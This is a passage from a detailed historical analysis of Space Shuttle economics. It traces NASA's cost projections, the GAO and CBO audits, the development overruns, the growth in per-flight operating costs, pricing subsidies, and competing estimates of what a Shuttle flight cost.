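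Heiss and Morgenstern acknowledged other weaknesses. They could not fully vouch for the Aerospace Corporation's cost data, and secrecy prevented them from judging whether the military missions were necessary. They wrote that NASA had no firm and detailed programme for the 1980s, and called this "by far the weakest point in the entire NASA effort". They also thought it improper to justify a Shuttle on the grounds that it would make many flights possible, since the country had to want the flights first.

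Their method was unfair to the Shuttle in one respect. It counted only savings on missions that expendable rockets could also perform, so it gave no value to anything that only a Shuttle could do or to any new demand that cheaper flights might create. Theurer points out that under this method even an anti-gravity machine that made spaceflight free would have justified an investment of only $15 billion.

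### From 581 flights to 779

NASA's public case for the Shuttle, presented on 15 March 1972, assumed 581 flights up to 1990, a number between those in Mathematica's two mission models. NASA estimated that the whole programme, including payloads, would cost $43.1 billion with the Shuttle and $48.3 billion with existing expendable launchers, in 1971 dollars. The $43.1 billion consisted of $8.1 billion for acquisition and $35.0 billion for the years from 1979 to 1990.

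The saving of $5.2 billion again depended on payloads. According to GAO, payloads would cost $26.8 billion with the Shuttle and $35.1 billion without it, so everything else would cost about $3 billion more with the Shuttle. NASA did not control about $2.6 billion of the payload saving, which was to come from military satellites. NASA also left the new expendable rockets out of its comparison. Reports by the Aerospace Corporation put the total cost with them at $45.7 billion, which would have halved the Shuttle's saving to $2.6 billion.

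GAO was already auditing these estimates, at the request of Senator Walter Mondale, when NASA replaced them on 27 April 1973. The new mission model had 779 flights and ran to 1991. About a third of the flights were "sorties", in which the Shuttle would carry experiments into orbit, serve as the laboratory and bring them back. Expendable rockets could not do this and would need a space station for the same research. NASA now expected a saving of $16.0 billion, three times its estimate from the year before.

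In May NASA also supplied a version of the new model with only 581 flights. It makes it possible to separate the effect of the extra flights from that of the other changes. The table is in billions of dollars, at 1971 prices in the first column and 1972 prices in the others:

| | 1972 model, 581 flights | 1973 model, 581 flights | 1973 model, 779 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing expendables | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.2 |
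| Shuttle | 43.1 | 45.1 | 50.2 |
| Total saving | 5.2 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Saving on payloads alone | 8.3 | 13.7 | 19.9 |

The total saving grew by $10.8 billion, of which $6.4 billion came from the extra 198 flights. The other $4.4 billion came from new assumptions about the missions and their costs, with a little from inflation. NASA could therefore nearly double the Shuttle's advantage without adding flights or making the vehicle cheaper. Meanwhile, the expected saving on payloads had risen from the few hundred million dollars a year that RAND thought plausible in 1970 to more than $1.5 billion a year.

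GAO had no time to check the new estimates, so its detailed criticisms apply to the March 1972 ones. It did note that nearly all of the additional saving came from payload costs. The payload estimates were even less certain than the Shuttle estimates, because detailed engineering design had not yet begun on most of the payloads.

### The auditors' doubts about the Shuttle's costs

GAO presented nine issues to NASA, including the number of orbiters, and published its report in June 1973. NASA planned to buy five orbiters for the 581 flights, while a draft Air Force memorandum suggested that eight might be necessary. NASA replied that three could do all the work on a two-shift, five-day week, with the other two as spares. It expected to lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights and said that its contingency fund would cover the cost of a sixth, about $250 million.

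GAO looked for comparable vehicles but admitted that none was very close. The loss rates of airliners and the X-15 rocket plane suggested that NASA would lose one or two orbiters over the 581 flights, while the early record of the F-111 military aircraft suggested about twelve. NASA eventually lost two orbiters in 135 flights, about 15 times the rate of one in 1,000 that it had assumed.

GAO also doubted the price of the external tank. NASA had estimated it from the weight and cost of the Saturn rockets, then assumed that a simpler design and cheaper manufacturing would greatly reduce it. GAO calculated that without those savings the tanks could cost up to twice as much. NASA objected that GAO had no proof of this. NASA had studied the tank more thoroughly than almost any other part of the Shuttle, and it thought the 1972 price was probably too high. Neither side could settle the matter,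 since NASA had not yet chosen a company to build the tank.

GAO had a more basic objection, which was that NASA's estimate included no continuing engineering support from the orbiter's manufacturer once the Shuttle was in service. GAO used a cost model based on earlier projects and thought that engineering support for manufacturing and improvements could cost over $1 billion across the programme. NASA replied that its estimate included $460 million elsewhere for engineers to support manufacturing. It said that it would make improvements only if they saved money or added new abilities, and would decide on each one separately. GAO answered that manufacturers often have to improve a new aircraft or missile just to make it perform as promised. This was a strong reply, because NASA was counting on a complicated new vehicle to work as designed from the beginning.

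NASA's figures for labour also looked low. It expected to launch the Shuttle with fewer people than it took to launch a Titan IIIC, a smaller rocket with no crew, and to maintain it with about as many people as the Air Force needed for a C-5A transport aircraft. Both the Titan and the C-5A cost less than half as much as the Shuttle, and neither had to return from orbit. NASA suggested that GAO had misread the staffing data, but gave no adequate explanation when GAO asked what the mistakes were. NASA had also assumed that civil servants would do more of the Shuttle's launch work, at lower rates than contractors charged, without giving the expendable rockets the same advantage.

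The reliability estimates also favoured the Shuttle. NASA assumed that 99.5 percent of Shuttle missions would succeed, compared with 97 percent of missions on expendable rockets. The Shuttle figure was a design goal, but NASA used it as the average for the entire programme. NASA cited the perfect record of the launch vehicles in the Gemini and Apollo programmes, but GAO noted that fewer than 95 percent of those missions had succeeded once aborted ones were counted. GAO thought it more realistic to assume that the Shuttle's success rate would start at 90 percent and rise to 99.5, averaging about 97. Over 581 flights, this would mean about 17 failures instead of 3. Most of the cost of these failures would come from cutting missions short and flying them again. GAO's method, together with corrections to the figures for expendable rockets, would have shifted the comparison against the Shuttle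 by several hundred million dollars.

NASA responded that engineers have to design reliability into a vehicle and cannot get it just by flying more. GAO pointed to expendable launchers, whose success rate had risen from about 85 percent in the early 1960s to about 95 percent in the second half of the decade. Both claims can be true, since engineers often learn from failures what to redesign.

Some of GAO's corrections favoured the Shuttle. NASA had included about $100 million that it had already spent, which should not affect a choice about the future. It had also left out roughly $200 million in quantity discounts when it raised the number of flights from 440 to 581. Other corrections raised the Shuttle's cost. NASA had omitted the orbiter's hydraulic system, which GAO priced at $58 million and NASA at perhaps $2 million, and $100 million for running a second launch site. The estimate for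 the new expendable rockets left out $400 million that NASA could save by reusing their boosters, but NASA said that it also understated their development cost by about $1 billion.

NASA said the same contingency fund would pay for a sixth orbiter, the missing hydraulics and any improvements needed to make the Shuttle meet its specifications. GAO concluded that NASA was using the fund for problems it already knew about, and questioned whether enough would remain for unexpected ones. It thought an overrun was quite likely.

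### Why the Shuttle's advantage vanished

GAO then took NASA's costs for 581 flights as they stood and discounted them at 10 percent. NASA argued that the comparison should not stop in 1990, because the Shuttle would remain useful for much longer, so GAO also extended it to 2000 and 2020. The results are in billions of 1971 dollars:

| Spending up to | Existing expendables | New expendables | Shuttle |
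|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, undiscounted | 51.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 |
| 1990, discounted | 14.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| 2000, undiscounted | 90.0 | 85.0 | 70.8 |
| 2000, discounted | 17.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| 2020, undiscounted | 168.1 | 159.3 | 123.4 |
| 2020, discounted | 19.7 | 18.5 | 18.1 |

(The undiscounted totals to 1990 are higher than those of March 1972 because NASA added the purchases it would need to keep flying after that year.)

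Up to 1990, the Shuttle would save $6.5 billion compared with existing launchers before discounting, but would cost $0.2 billion more after discounting. The result changes because NASA would spend most of the acquisition money in the 1970s and receive the savings in the 1980s. At a 10 percent discount rate, a dollar spent in 1976 is worth 62 cents in 1971, and a dollar saved in 1985 is worth only 26 cents. Each extra dollar spent in 1976 would therefore have to save $2.36 in 1985 to break even.

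GAO's calculation gave the Shuttle no credit for orbiters that could still fly in 1990, but this made little difference. Crediting five orbiters at their full price of $250 million each would have lowered the Shuttle's cost by about $0.2 billion after discounting, making it roughly equal to that of the existing launchers. The new expendables would still have been about $0.8 billion cheaper than the Shuttle.

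Extending the period helped the Shuttle slightly. By 2020, it would have saved almost $36 billion compared with the new expendables, but only $0.4 billion after discounting. This result depended on the same vehicle flying at the same rate for some forty years. GAO doubted that it would, because new technology or a change of policy might end the Shuttle's use sooner. NASA retired it in 2011.

In a letter of 21 May 1973, Fletcher complained that GAO had avoided the fundamental issue of the proper discount rate. He said there was excellent economic support for lower rates, which would make the Shuttle look far better. GAO replied that OMB prescribed 10 percent, that Mathematica had used it too, and that a higher rate would make the Shuttle look worse. Heiss and Morgenstern had already remarked that opponents of a project want high discount rates and its advocates want low ones.

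NASA also sent GAO its own discounted figures for the 1973 missions, which GAO printed without checking. For 779 flights, NASA estimated costs up to 1990 of $14.4 billion with the Shuttle and $16.8 billion with existing launchers. For 581 flights, the estimates were $13.4 billion and $14.1 billion. The Shuttle was therefore cheaper under the new assumptions, but NASA provided no such estimate for the new expendable launchers, which had been the stronger competitor.

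### Whether the economics mattered

GAO thought that the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the launch vehicles, and that a large enough reduction in flights could make expendable rockets cheaper. Fletcher denied that the case was so sensitive to the missions. But by NASA's own figures, cutting the 1973 model from 779 flights to 581, or 25 percent, lowered the undiscounted saving by 40 percent. If the saving kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about 280 flights, more than twice as many as the Shuttle ever made.

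Fletcher was also confident about development costs, and wrote in the letter that there was "no way that we can see for shuttle costs to erase shuttle savings". This was reasonable arithmetic on the new figures, since the $8.1 billion acquisition cost could almost have tripled before it used up an undiscounted saving of $16 billion. But the $16 billion was a forecast that depended on satellites nobody had designed and flights Congress had not approved. Fletcher added that NASA had completed Apollo without an overrun. GAO, which had not reviewed Apollo's estimates, replied that success with one system does not guarantee success with the next.

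NASA's final defence was that the savings were not the main point. It told GAO in April 1973 that the Shuttle's justification "in the first instance is not economics", and it had said something similar in March 1972. It emphasised what the Shuttle would allow people to do, such as retrieving satellites and working routinely in space. Theurer, however, remembers that in 1971 the Shuttle team felt the country would not pay for another adventure like Apollo, and that they had to show the Shuttle to be an economical workhorse.

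GAO agreed that cost comparisons should not decide the matter. It advised Congress to consider whether it wanted the missions in NASA's model because, GAO said, Congress had never had the chance to review them in detail. It also recommended that Congress re-examine the Shuttle's estimates every year, and noted that Congress could still choose expendable rockets if the costs grew too much.

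## How much did costs grow before the Shuttle entered service?

GAO thought in 1973 that an overrun was likely, and it was right. Its 1982 report *NASA Must Reconsider Operations Pricing Policy To Compensate For Cost Growth* gave the development cost as $9.9 billion, nearly twice the $5.15 billion that NASA had promised, but most of the difference was inflation. The expected cost of each flight grew much faster in constant dollars, with NASA's estimate rising by 73 percent between June 1976 and September 1980, before the Shuttle had reached orbit.

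### Development cost in 1971 dollars

NASA made its estimate in 1971 dollars but spent most of the money in the second half of the decade, when prices were much higher. The historian Howard McCurdy used a price index for the aerospace industry to convert the $9.9 billion to 1971 dollars and got $5.9 billion, about $750 million, or 15 percent, more than NASA had estimated. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) repeats the calculation and calls the overrun comparatively small for such a complex programme. Higher prices raised the bill by about 68 percent and so account for most of the apparent near-doubling.

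GAO labelled the $9.9 billion "1982 dollars", as if it were a constant-dollar figure, which is almost certainly a mistake. Even if the sum were in 1981 prices, it would equal only about $4.8 billion in 1971 prices at the rates in Pielke's table. NASA would then have finished under budget, but it had already announced increases. McCurdy treats the sum as then-year dollars, which makes much more sense.

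Banks (1991), in *The space shuttle program*, put the overrun on research and development at 30 percent, twice McCurdy's figure. A different price index could explain the whole gap. McCurdy's conversion implies that prices over the life of the project averaged 68 percent above those of 1971. If they had averaged 48 percent above, the same $9.9 billion would be a 30 percent overrun. No single index is correct for a new kind of spacecraft, so a range of 15 to 30 percent is safer than either number.

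Inflation also raised costs more than NASA expected. In 1976 NASA expected development to cost $6.94 billion in then-year dollars and acknowledged a cost of about $5.22 billion in 1971 dollars. Those figures imply average prices about a third above the 1971 level, half the rise in McCurdy's conversion. Some of the difference came from NASA's delays, which pushed work into later years, when prices were higher.

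### What NASA cut, postponed or moved

NASA kept the official overrun low partly by changing what it counted as development. Staats (1977), in *Space Transportation System*, reported that NASA had announced only $70 million of real growth by February 1976, or 1.4 percent of the original estimate. Over the following year, the NASA centres in charge raised their estimates by about $147 million. NASA offset this increase by cutting or dropping tasks worth $110 million and moving another $37 million to later years. The main contractors expected the orbiters and engines to cost at least $268 million more than NASA did.

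Much of what NASA gave up was testing. It deleted, reduced or postponed tests of how the vehicle would cope with the vacuum and temperatures of space, and with the noise and vibration of launch. Staats warned that skipping such tests could lead to expensive redesign later. NASA also reduced the number of orbital test flights from six to four. The fifth and sixth flights became operational, and GAO noted in 1982 that this moved the cost of their external tanks from the development budget to the operating budget. The change lowered the reported cost of development without reducing total spending on the tanks.

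By 1976 the estimate for refurbishing the two development orbiters and building three more had risen from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion in 1971 dollars. Staats traced about $200 million of the increase to a one-year delay in starting production, and at least $181 million to tasks that NASA had moved from development and operations to the production budget. He could not find a specific cause for the rest.

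Adding the two budgets together removes most of the effect of these transfers. NASA originally expected to spend $6.15 billion on development and orbiters. The final development cost plus the 1976 estimate for orbiters comes to about $7.4 billion, an overrun of 20 percent. Orbiters became more expensive after 1976. Dethloff writes that each was supposed to cost $550–600 million but ended up costing more than $1 billion.

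NASA's estimates of the development cost excluded its civil servants' salaries, their travel and some related costs, which it paid from a separate part of its research and development appropriation. Staats put these at about $2.3 billion for Shuttle development alone. They would have added about a third to the 1976 figure of $6.94 billion. They do not affect the percentage overrun, because NASA left them out of both the original estimate and the later ones.

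NASA did all this rearranging because the OMB still limited how much it could spend each year. To stay within the limits, NASA extended the development schedule twice, by 13 to 15 months in total. GAO estimated in April 1976 that stretching out the work would add $316 million because prices would be higher by the time NASA paid for it. NASA did not count this as cost growth, since it had made its commitment to Congress in 1971 dollars, but Congress still had to provide the money.

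The delays also cut into the reserves NASA had set aside for technical problems. By 1977, with the hardest technical work still to come, it had spent over 60 percent of them on coping with the annual limits. An outside panel advising NASA on safety found "little schedule margin, funds, or extra test hardware" in any of the major test programmes.

### The engines and the tiles

NASA had planned the first launch for March 1978, but it took place three years late, in April 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes Heppenheimer's rough estimate that budget cuts, the main engines and the heat-shield tiles each caused one year of the delay.

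The engines ran at very high pressure, and NASA wanted each to fly 55 times before a major overhaul. The worst early problem was in a turbopump, a fast-spinning pump that forces hydrogen into the engine. It vibrated so much that its bearings wore out and it failed, so engineers could not run the engines at full thrust. By 1977 they had been investigating for over a year, and NASA still believed they could solve the problem without delaying the first crewed orbital flight. That year an engine also caught fire 70 seconds into a test and damaged the test stand. According to Dethloff, engineers test-fired the engines more than 650 times between 1977 and 1980.

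NASA's way of testing made these failures more expensive. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, reviewed the engine in February 1979. It criticised NASA for assuming that each part would work when first installed. This would save time and equipment if the parts worked, but a part that failed could put an entire engine at risk. The committee also thought it was too early to certify the engine for flight, because the version being tested would differ from the one on the Shuttle.

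Engineers had to invent the tiles, and the first ones were too fragile. A prototype crumbled when they fired a .22 slug at it to simulate a meteorite impact. They made the tiles thicker and changed the material, then had to develop new glues to attach them. Fitting about 31,000 tiles took 670,000 hours of labour, or roughly 22 hours per tile.

Lack of money made this work less efficient. Engineers at Rockwell, formerly North American Rockwell, complained that funding shortages forced them to do tile work late and in the wrong order. Budget limits often led managers to postpone quality tests, so workers found faults later than they should have. The number of engineering drawings for the heat shield grew from 18,750 to 25,456. The factory also produced fewer acceptable tiles than NASA expected, and a two-month strike delayed deliveries.

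NASA was anxious to appear on schedule for launch, so in March 1979 it flew Columbia from the factory in California to the launch site in Florida with only 24,000 tiles in place, about 6,000 short. Workers would install the rest there. Columbia did not launch for another two years.

In its forecasts from this period, NASA badly underestimated the remaining work. In August 1978 its officials gave a 15 percent chance of a first orbital flight by September 1979 and an 85 percent chance by March 1980. The flight came 13 months after the second date. One miss cannot prove that the odds were wrong, but the National Research Council's committee was already more pessimistic about the engines.

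### The request for $185 million

In early 1979 NASA asked Congress for an extra $185 million for that fiscal year. GAO itemized the request in a letter to the Senate Budget Committee dated 16 March: $61.5 million for the orbiter, $48.0 million for the engines, $36.7 million for the boosters, $27.1 million for the tank and $19.5 million for launch and landing facilities. Small savings on spares and equipment offset part of these increases.

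The problems went well beyond the engines and tiles. Rockwell had underestimated the labour needed to build the orbiter's structure, which gained more than a thousand secondary parts. Designers had to add insulation to the tank while reducing its weight. Thiokol had to take apart one of its test motors and cast the propellant again. The software, spacesuits and flight simulators also cost more than NASA had planned.

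NASA argued that refusing the $185 million would be a false economy, because it would add $583 million to the cost of development and production. Its reasoning for the development part, in 1980 dollars, was as follows:

- stopping and restarting work at the main contractors would cost $74 million
- disruption at subcontractors would cost $37 million
- NASA would have to support a larger workforce than planned in 1980, which would cost $120 million
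- five more months of development would cost $200 million, or $40 million a month.

These add up to $431 million, and NASA expected another $152 million in extra production costs. GAO said it could not vouch for the figures. NASA had a motive to make refusal look expensive, and it had already started spending as though Congress had agreed, which left less time to adjust. Still, $40 million a month is plausible for a project that employed thousands of specialists. At that rate, the further delay from November 1979, NASA's target at the time, to April 1981 would have cost about $680 million.

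That would explain nearly a third of the remaining growth. In March 1979 NASA expected development to cost $7.7 billion in total, only 11 percent more than it had expected in 1976. The final figure was $2.2 billion higher. For most of the decade, the development budget did not reflect the extent of the project's problems because NASA had postponed tests that would have revealed them.

President Jimmy Carter's White House reviewed whether the programme was worth continuing in 1979, when officials thought it was a billion dollars over budget. The work went on mainly because the United States needed the Shuttle to launch the intelligence satellites that would check Soviet compliance with the SALT II arms treaty, rather than because it promised cheap flights.

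NASA also declared the Shuttle operational before it had met all of its original design goals. In a study written after the first operational flight in November 1982, GAO staff said that the Shuttle needed further modifications to carry its full 65,000 pounds. NASA would have to keep paying for development to reach the original goals. Even after the 15 percent overrun, the Shuttle was therefore less capable than the vehicle NASA had described in 1972.

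### The projected cost of a flight

In June 1976 NASA estimated that 572 flights between 1980 and 1991 would cost $9.2 billion to operate, or $16.1 million each, in 1975 dollars. The March 1972 estimate was $10.4 million per flight in 1971 dollars, which equals about $14.5 million in 1976 prices and somewhat less in 1975 prices. The estimated cost per flight had therefore grown by at least 11 percent in real terms.

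By September 1980 the average had reached $27.9 million, about twice the 1972 figure after inflation. GAO had trouble finding out why. It complained that NASA was slow to hand over data, and on 15 April 1981, the day after Columbia landed from its first flight, it sent a formal demand for the records. Its report contains this breakdown, in millions of 1975 dollars per flight:

| | June 1976 | September 1980 | Change |
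|---|---|---|---|
| Solid rocket boosters | 3.55 | 6.98 | +3.43 |
| External tank | 3.04 | 6.22 | +3.18 |
| Flight operations support | 2.82 | 5.01 | +2.19 |
| Orbiter spares | 0.63 | 0.87 | +0.24 |
| Main engines | 0.31 | 0.48 | +0.17 |
| Contract administration | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.04 |
| Crew equipment | 0.26 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Launch operations, Florida | 4.29 | 5.11 | +0.82 |
| Launch operations, California | 4.10 | 12.45 | +8.35 |
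| **Average for a whole flight** | **16.1** | **27.9** | **+11.8** |

(Each flight needs only one of the two launch sites. The average also includes propellants and spares for ground equipment, which cost about $1 million per flight.)

More than half of the increase in this table came from the boosters and the tank, which looked like the simpler parts of the vehicle. Any added work on them recurred with every flight. The engines and tiles, which dominate accounts of the Shuttle's development, hardly affect the table. The cost of solving an engine problem, even an expensive one, would mostly stay in the development budget.

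The increase in cost per flight came mainly from the total operating cost, which rose by almost half, from $9.2 billion to about $13.6 billion. NASA also now expected to fly 15 percent fewer flights, 487 instead of 572, but that change alone would have raised the cost per flight to only about $18.9 million.

### Why each part became more expensive

NASA redesigned parts of the boosters as it learned more about them, and the changes required more hardware, handling, inspection and labour. The 1976 estimate had omitted some regular expenses, such as the kits for refurbishing a booster between flights. Interruptions in production added to the cost, and with fewer flights ahead, workers would have less chance to get faster with practice.

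Inflation contributed to the cost growth even though the figures were supposed to exclude it. NASA used a government index to convert costs to 1975 dollars, but some suppliers' prices rose faster than the index. Materials used up in the rocket motors cost 64 percent more than they would have if their prices had followed the index. This was still a real increase for NASA if other prices rose more slowly, but better engineering could not have prevented it.

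The tank needed more complicated insulation and a stronger structure. NASA added protection against ice, which could break off and damage the orbiter's tiles, and a range safety system, which lets ground controllers destroy a vehicle that goes off course. It also had to pay to make the tank lighter. The first estimate had left out some equipment that the government and contractors supplied, and NASA had since worked out more fully what it would need for spare parts, transport by barge and continuing engineering support. In 1973 GAO had warned about the price of the tank and the lack of engineering support in NASA's estimates.

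Flight operations support covers mission planning and the control centre in Houston. NASA raised its staff for this work from 3,523 to 5,071, or 44 percent. Planning a flight had turned out to be more complicated than expected, and the control centre needed three shifts a day, seven days a week. Engineers also had to adapt the software and the simulators for each mission because the cargo and flight plan kept changing.

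NASA raised its staffing estimate for the Florida launch site from 5,423 to 6,837 people. About two-thirds of the added staff would prepare the vehicle for launch or refurbish it afterwards, work that included fitting tiles. But the site's cost per launch rose by 19 percent, far less than in Houston.

The California site, at Vandenberg Air Force Base, had the largest increase, with the cost of launch operations tripling to $12.45 million per flight. NASA's study of the growth did not explain this. GAO pointed to the drop in planned launches from 173 to 125, but spreading the same total over fewer launches would have raised the cost only to about $5.7 million. Only about a quarter of all flights would start from California, so the effect on the average was smaller than the table might suggest.

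Some of the orbiter's parts were also going to wear out much earlier than their designers had intended:

| Part | Original plan | Estimate in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary power units | 50 missions | 10 missions |
| Wheels | 36 flights | 1 flight |
| Fuel cells, which generate electricity | 2,000 hours | 600–800 hours |
| Nose cap and front edges of the wings | 100 missions | 20–50 missions |
| Main engines, before overhaul | 55 flights | 40 flights |

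Although these failures are striking for a vehicle built for reuse, orbiter spares and main engines together added only $0.41 million per flight, about 3 percent of the total increase. The figures were still forecasts, since no orbiter had yet flown in space. Short-lived parts would matter more if replacing them kept an orbiter on the ground and reduced its flights each year.

A few estimates went down. NASA had assumed that it would replace ground equipment as often as aircraft operators do, and this proved too pessimistic. The price of liquid hydrogen also fell by 19 percent. Together with savings on crew equipment, these changes cut the estimated cost of a launch from Florida by about $0.3 million.

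According to NASA's data, design changes, new requirements and inaccurate estimates caused at least half of the growth. GAO said it had seen the same causes in many other large development projects. It expected the cost to rise further and identified possible increases of up to $2.6 million per flight, which would have brought the cost of each flight to about $30.5 million. Banks gives a larger overrun, 120 percent, for the average cost per flight in the first three years of operation.

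### Prices that NASA could not raise

NASA had already promised low prices in 1977, when it offered companies, foreign governments and civilian US agencies a whole Shuttle flight for $18 million in 1975 dollars. This was only 12 percent above the 1976 estimate of $16.1 million. Payments would rise with inflation, but NASA could not pass on any real increase in its costs for the first three full years of operation, which became fiscal years 1983 to 1985.

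The $18 million was an average over twelve years. NASA knew that the few early flights would cost more, but it wanted customers to switch from expendable rockets straight away. It planned to lose money at first and make it back later, when flights became cheap and frequent. If those later flights did not come, a new airline with the same plan would go bankrupt, whereas NASA would have to take the money from its other programmes or ask Congress for more.

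The military got a better deal. It would pay $12.2 million per flight for the first six years, and NASA could never recover any losses from that period. The price covered only items such as the tank, booster refurbishment and spare parts. NASA expected these to cost $9.2 million per flight and added $3 million for unexpected increases. By November 1980 it estimated their cost at $21.0 million, so it would lose $8.8 million on each of 29 military flights, or about $255 million in total.

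The two sides had agreed to exchange other services without payment. The Air Force would launch both civilian and military flights from California, while NASA would launch military flights from Florida and control all of them from Houston. In 1977 the exchange looked nearly even, with the Air Force providing services worth $722 million and NASA providing $710 million. By September 1980 the plans included more military flights and fewer civilian launches from California, so NASA would provide services worth $1,325 million and receive only $835 million. Including the loss on prices, the agreement would cost NASA about $745 million over twelve years.

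GAO then estimated the subsidy for the first three years. NASA expected to spend $2.53 billion on 44 flights, or $57.5 million per flight, about twice the twelve-year average. The table is in millions of 1975 dollars:

| Customer | Flights | Cost | Payment to NASA | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, foreign governments and civilian agencies | 15 | 862.5 | 270.0 | 592.5 |
| US military | 13 | 747.5 | 158.6 | 588.9 |
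| NASA itself | 16 | 920.0 | – | – |
| Total | 44 | 2,530.0 | 428.6 | 1,181.4 |

NASA would pay $2.1 billion of the total while using only 36 percent of the flights. It had always expected to pay most of the early costs. When Congress approved the policy in 1977, NASA's share was 82 percent, but it then expected to use 55 percent of the flights.

Most of the $1.2 billion shortfall came from the decision to charge an average price, not from the growth in that average. If all 28 outside flights had paid the new average of $27.9 million, NASA would still have been about $830 million short in the first three years, but it could have hoped to recover that loss from later customers. In August 1980 NASA calculated that civilian customers would have to pay at least $27.6 million from 1986 onwards, a rise of more than half, even if costs stopped growing. By June 1981 it had also cut the number of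 flights in the first three years from 44 to 30.

NASA charged some customers a separate fee for the use of its orbiters and facilities, but also set this fee too low. It calculated the orbiter part, about $1.5 million per flight in 1977 dollars, as though each orbiter would fly 500 times. Using the design life of 100 flights would have raised that part to $7.3 million. The military and other US agencies did not pay the fee.

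GAO thought NASA's science programmes were paying for these arrangements. In 1981 NASA cancelled its spacecraft for the International Solar Polar Mission, a joint project with Europe, and delayed the Gamma Ray Observatory by about two years. NASA replied that the government was cutting spending generally and would have limited the science budget anyway. That may be true, but whatever the size of the budget, a $1.2 billion subsidy left less money for science.

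GAO urged NASA to raise its prices where contracts allowed, charge the military more, and show Congress each year how much it was subsidising each kind of customer. NASA was already renegotiating with the military and reviewing its prices for flights after 1985, but it refused to change the earlier civilian prices because it feared losing customers' confidence. Congress and the OMB later approved a revised pricing policy, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

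## What did a flight cost once the Shuttle was flying?

Published figures for the cost of a Shuttle flight range from $42 million to almost $1.6 billion, mainly because they include very different costs. Inflation explains little of the difference. In 2010 dollars, the main figures still range from about $63 million to almost $1.6 billion.

The early flights were expensive even by NASA's own forecasts. In 1977 Staats reported that a flight would cost about $29 million on average during the first three years of operation. By early 1981 the forecast for those years had doubled to $57.5 million. For the first eight operational flights it was $116 million, a figure that GAO called "staggering". These amounts cover only operating costs and are in 1975 dollars. In 2010 dollars, $116 million would be almost $400 million. NASA still expected the average to fall as flights became more frequent, so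 any estimate of the normal cost of a flight depended on a guess about how often the Shuttle would fly.

### Five prices for the same flight

In March 1985 NASA was proposing to charge foreign and commercial customers $87 million per flight from 1989. Its original price, set in 1977, was $38 million plus fees, and its price for 1986–88 was $71 million. (All three are in 1982 dollars.) Hanushek gave a Senate subcommittee the CBO's five estimates of what a flight in 1989 would cost, in millions of dollars:

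| Measure | What the CBO counted | 24 flights, 1982 dollars | 18 flights, 1982 dollars | 24 flights, 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run marginal cost | Operating costs that change with the number of flights | 42 | 42 | 85 |
| Long-run marginal cost | The same, plus a yearly charge for an orbiter to serve paying customers | 76 | 76 | 153 |
| Average operating cost | All operating costs | 84 | 98 | 170 |
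| Average full cost less development | All operating costs, orbiters at $1.7 billion each, and other investment | 106 | 128 | 214 |
| Average full cost | All operating costs and all investment, including development, at the original prices | 150 | 186 | 303 |

A price of $42 million made sense only while the Shuttle had spare capacity. If NASA needed another orbiter to serve its customers, the price should include the cost of that orbiter and rise to $76 million. Hanushek suggested using the higher price as a test. If customers still filled the Shuttle, NASA could buy another orbiter and expect them to cover its cost. The true figure might have been from $62 million to $105 million, because nobody knew how accurate NASA's operating estimates were.

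A price of $150 million, the average full cost of a flight, would recover all costs only if NASA filled all 24 flights. The CBO expected that price to drive away all but a few specialised foreign and commercial payloads. Fewer flights would raise the average full cost, which was $258 million at 12 flights a year.

Hanushek expected NASA to make at least 12 to 15 flights a year from 1989 to 1991, whatever it charged. After the loss of Challenger, NASA made 17 flights in those three years combined. The CBO's estimates are therefore useful for judging how much the definition of cost matters, but they are a poor guide to what flights cost in 1989.

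The Congressional Budget Office soon used marginal cost to assess whether to replace Challenger. It put the marginal cost at $65 million per flight in 1986 dollars, about a third more than its 1985 estimate after adjusting for inflation. An expendable rocket cost $60 million but could carry only 40 percent of a Shuttle load, so launching a full Shuttle load on rockets would cost $150 million. Buying the new orbiter would cost another $2.2 billion. Although the Shuttle as a whole was expensive, an extra orbiter could be good value if it added enough flights. With four more flights a year, the discounted cost from 1987 to 2000 would be $4.3 billion, compared with $5.0 billion for rockets. With only two more, the orbiter would cost $3.2 billion, compared with $2.7 billion for rockets.

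### The cost of a flight in 1993

NASA estimated that cancelling one flight in fiscal year 1993 would save $44.4 million. It put the average cost of a flight that year at $413.5 million, more than nine times as much. GAO examined both figures and explained what they covered.

The $44.4 million covered the hardware and materials that a flight used up, and the staff whom NASA could add or remove for a temporary change in the schedule. The $413.5 million also included the cost of being ready to fly eight or nine times a year. It covered most, but not all, of NASA's budget for Shuttle operations. It excluded more than $1 billion a year for upgrades, such as a new solid rocket motor, and the $30.2 billion that the government had spent on development, reusable hardware and facilities by the end of fiscal year 1992.

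These omissions were large. The Shuttle had made 52 flights by the end of 1992, so the $30.2 billion came to about $580 million per flight. Spread over all 135 flights the Shuttle eventually made, it still comes to $224 million each.

The yearly table compiled by Pielke gives a useful check on GAO's account. It shows $4.08 billion of spending for fiscal year 1993 and seven flights. Seven flights at $413.5 million would have cost $2.9 billion, which leaves about $1.2 billion, roughly the amount that GAO said the average excluded. The two sources therefore agree quite well, and together they give four costs for a flight in 1993:

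| What one counts | Cost per flight in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|
| The saving from cancelling one flight | $63 million |
| Average operating cost | $588 million |
| All Shuttle spending in 1993, divided by that year's flights | $828 million |
| All Shuttle spending since 1971, divided by all flights so far | about $2.0 billion |

The highest figure is 32 times the lowest, although all four are for the same vehicles in the same year. Programme cost per flight was higher in 1993 than when the Shuttle retired, because the cost of development had been spread over fewer flights.

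### Pielke and Byerly's total

Pielke and Radford Byerly, a colleague at the University of Colorado, published the best-known estimate of the whole cost in Nature in April 2011. They took figures for the Shuttle's spending in each fiscal year from NASA's budget documents, the Columbia accident report and an earlier paper by Pielke.

The familiar figure of $1.5 billion per flight comes from their total of $192 billion to the end of 2010. For the operational years, from 1982 to 2010, they gave an average of $1.2 billion per flight. Almost all of the difference comes from the $38 billion their table shows for 1971–81, when NASA was developing the system.

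The $1.2 billion covers everything the programme spent after 1981, including later upgrades and orbiters that NASA was still buying, so it is not an average operating cost. Spending was highest in 1987, at $9.4 billion in 2010 dollars, when NASA was replacing Challenger and made no flights. Flights were cheapest in 1997, when NASA flew eight times for about $517 million each, which was still more than ten times what it had promised in 1972.

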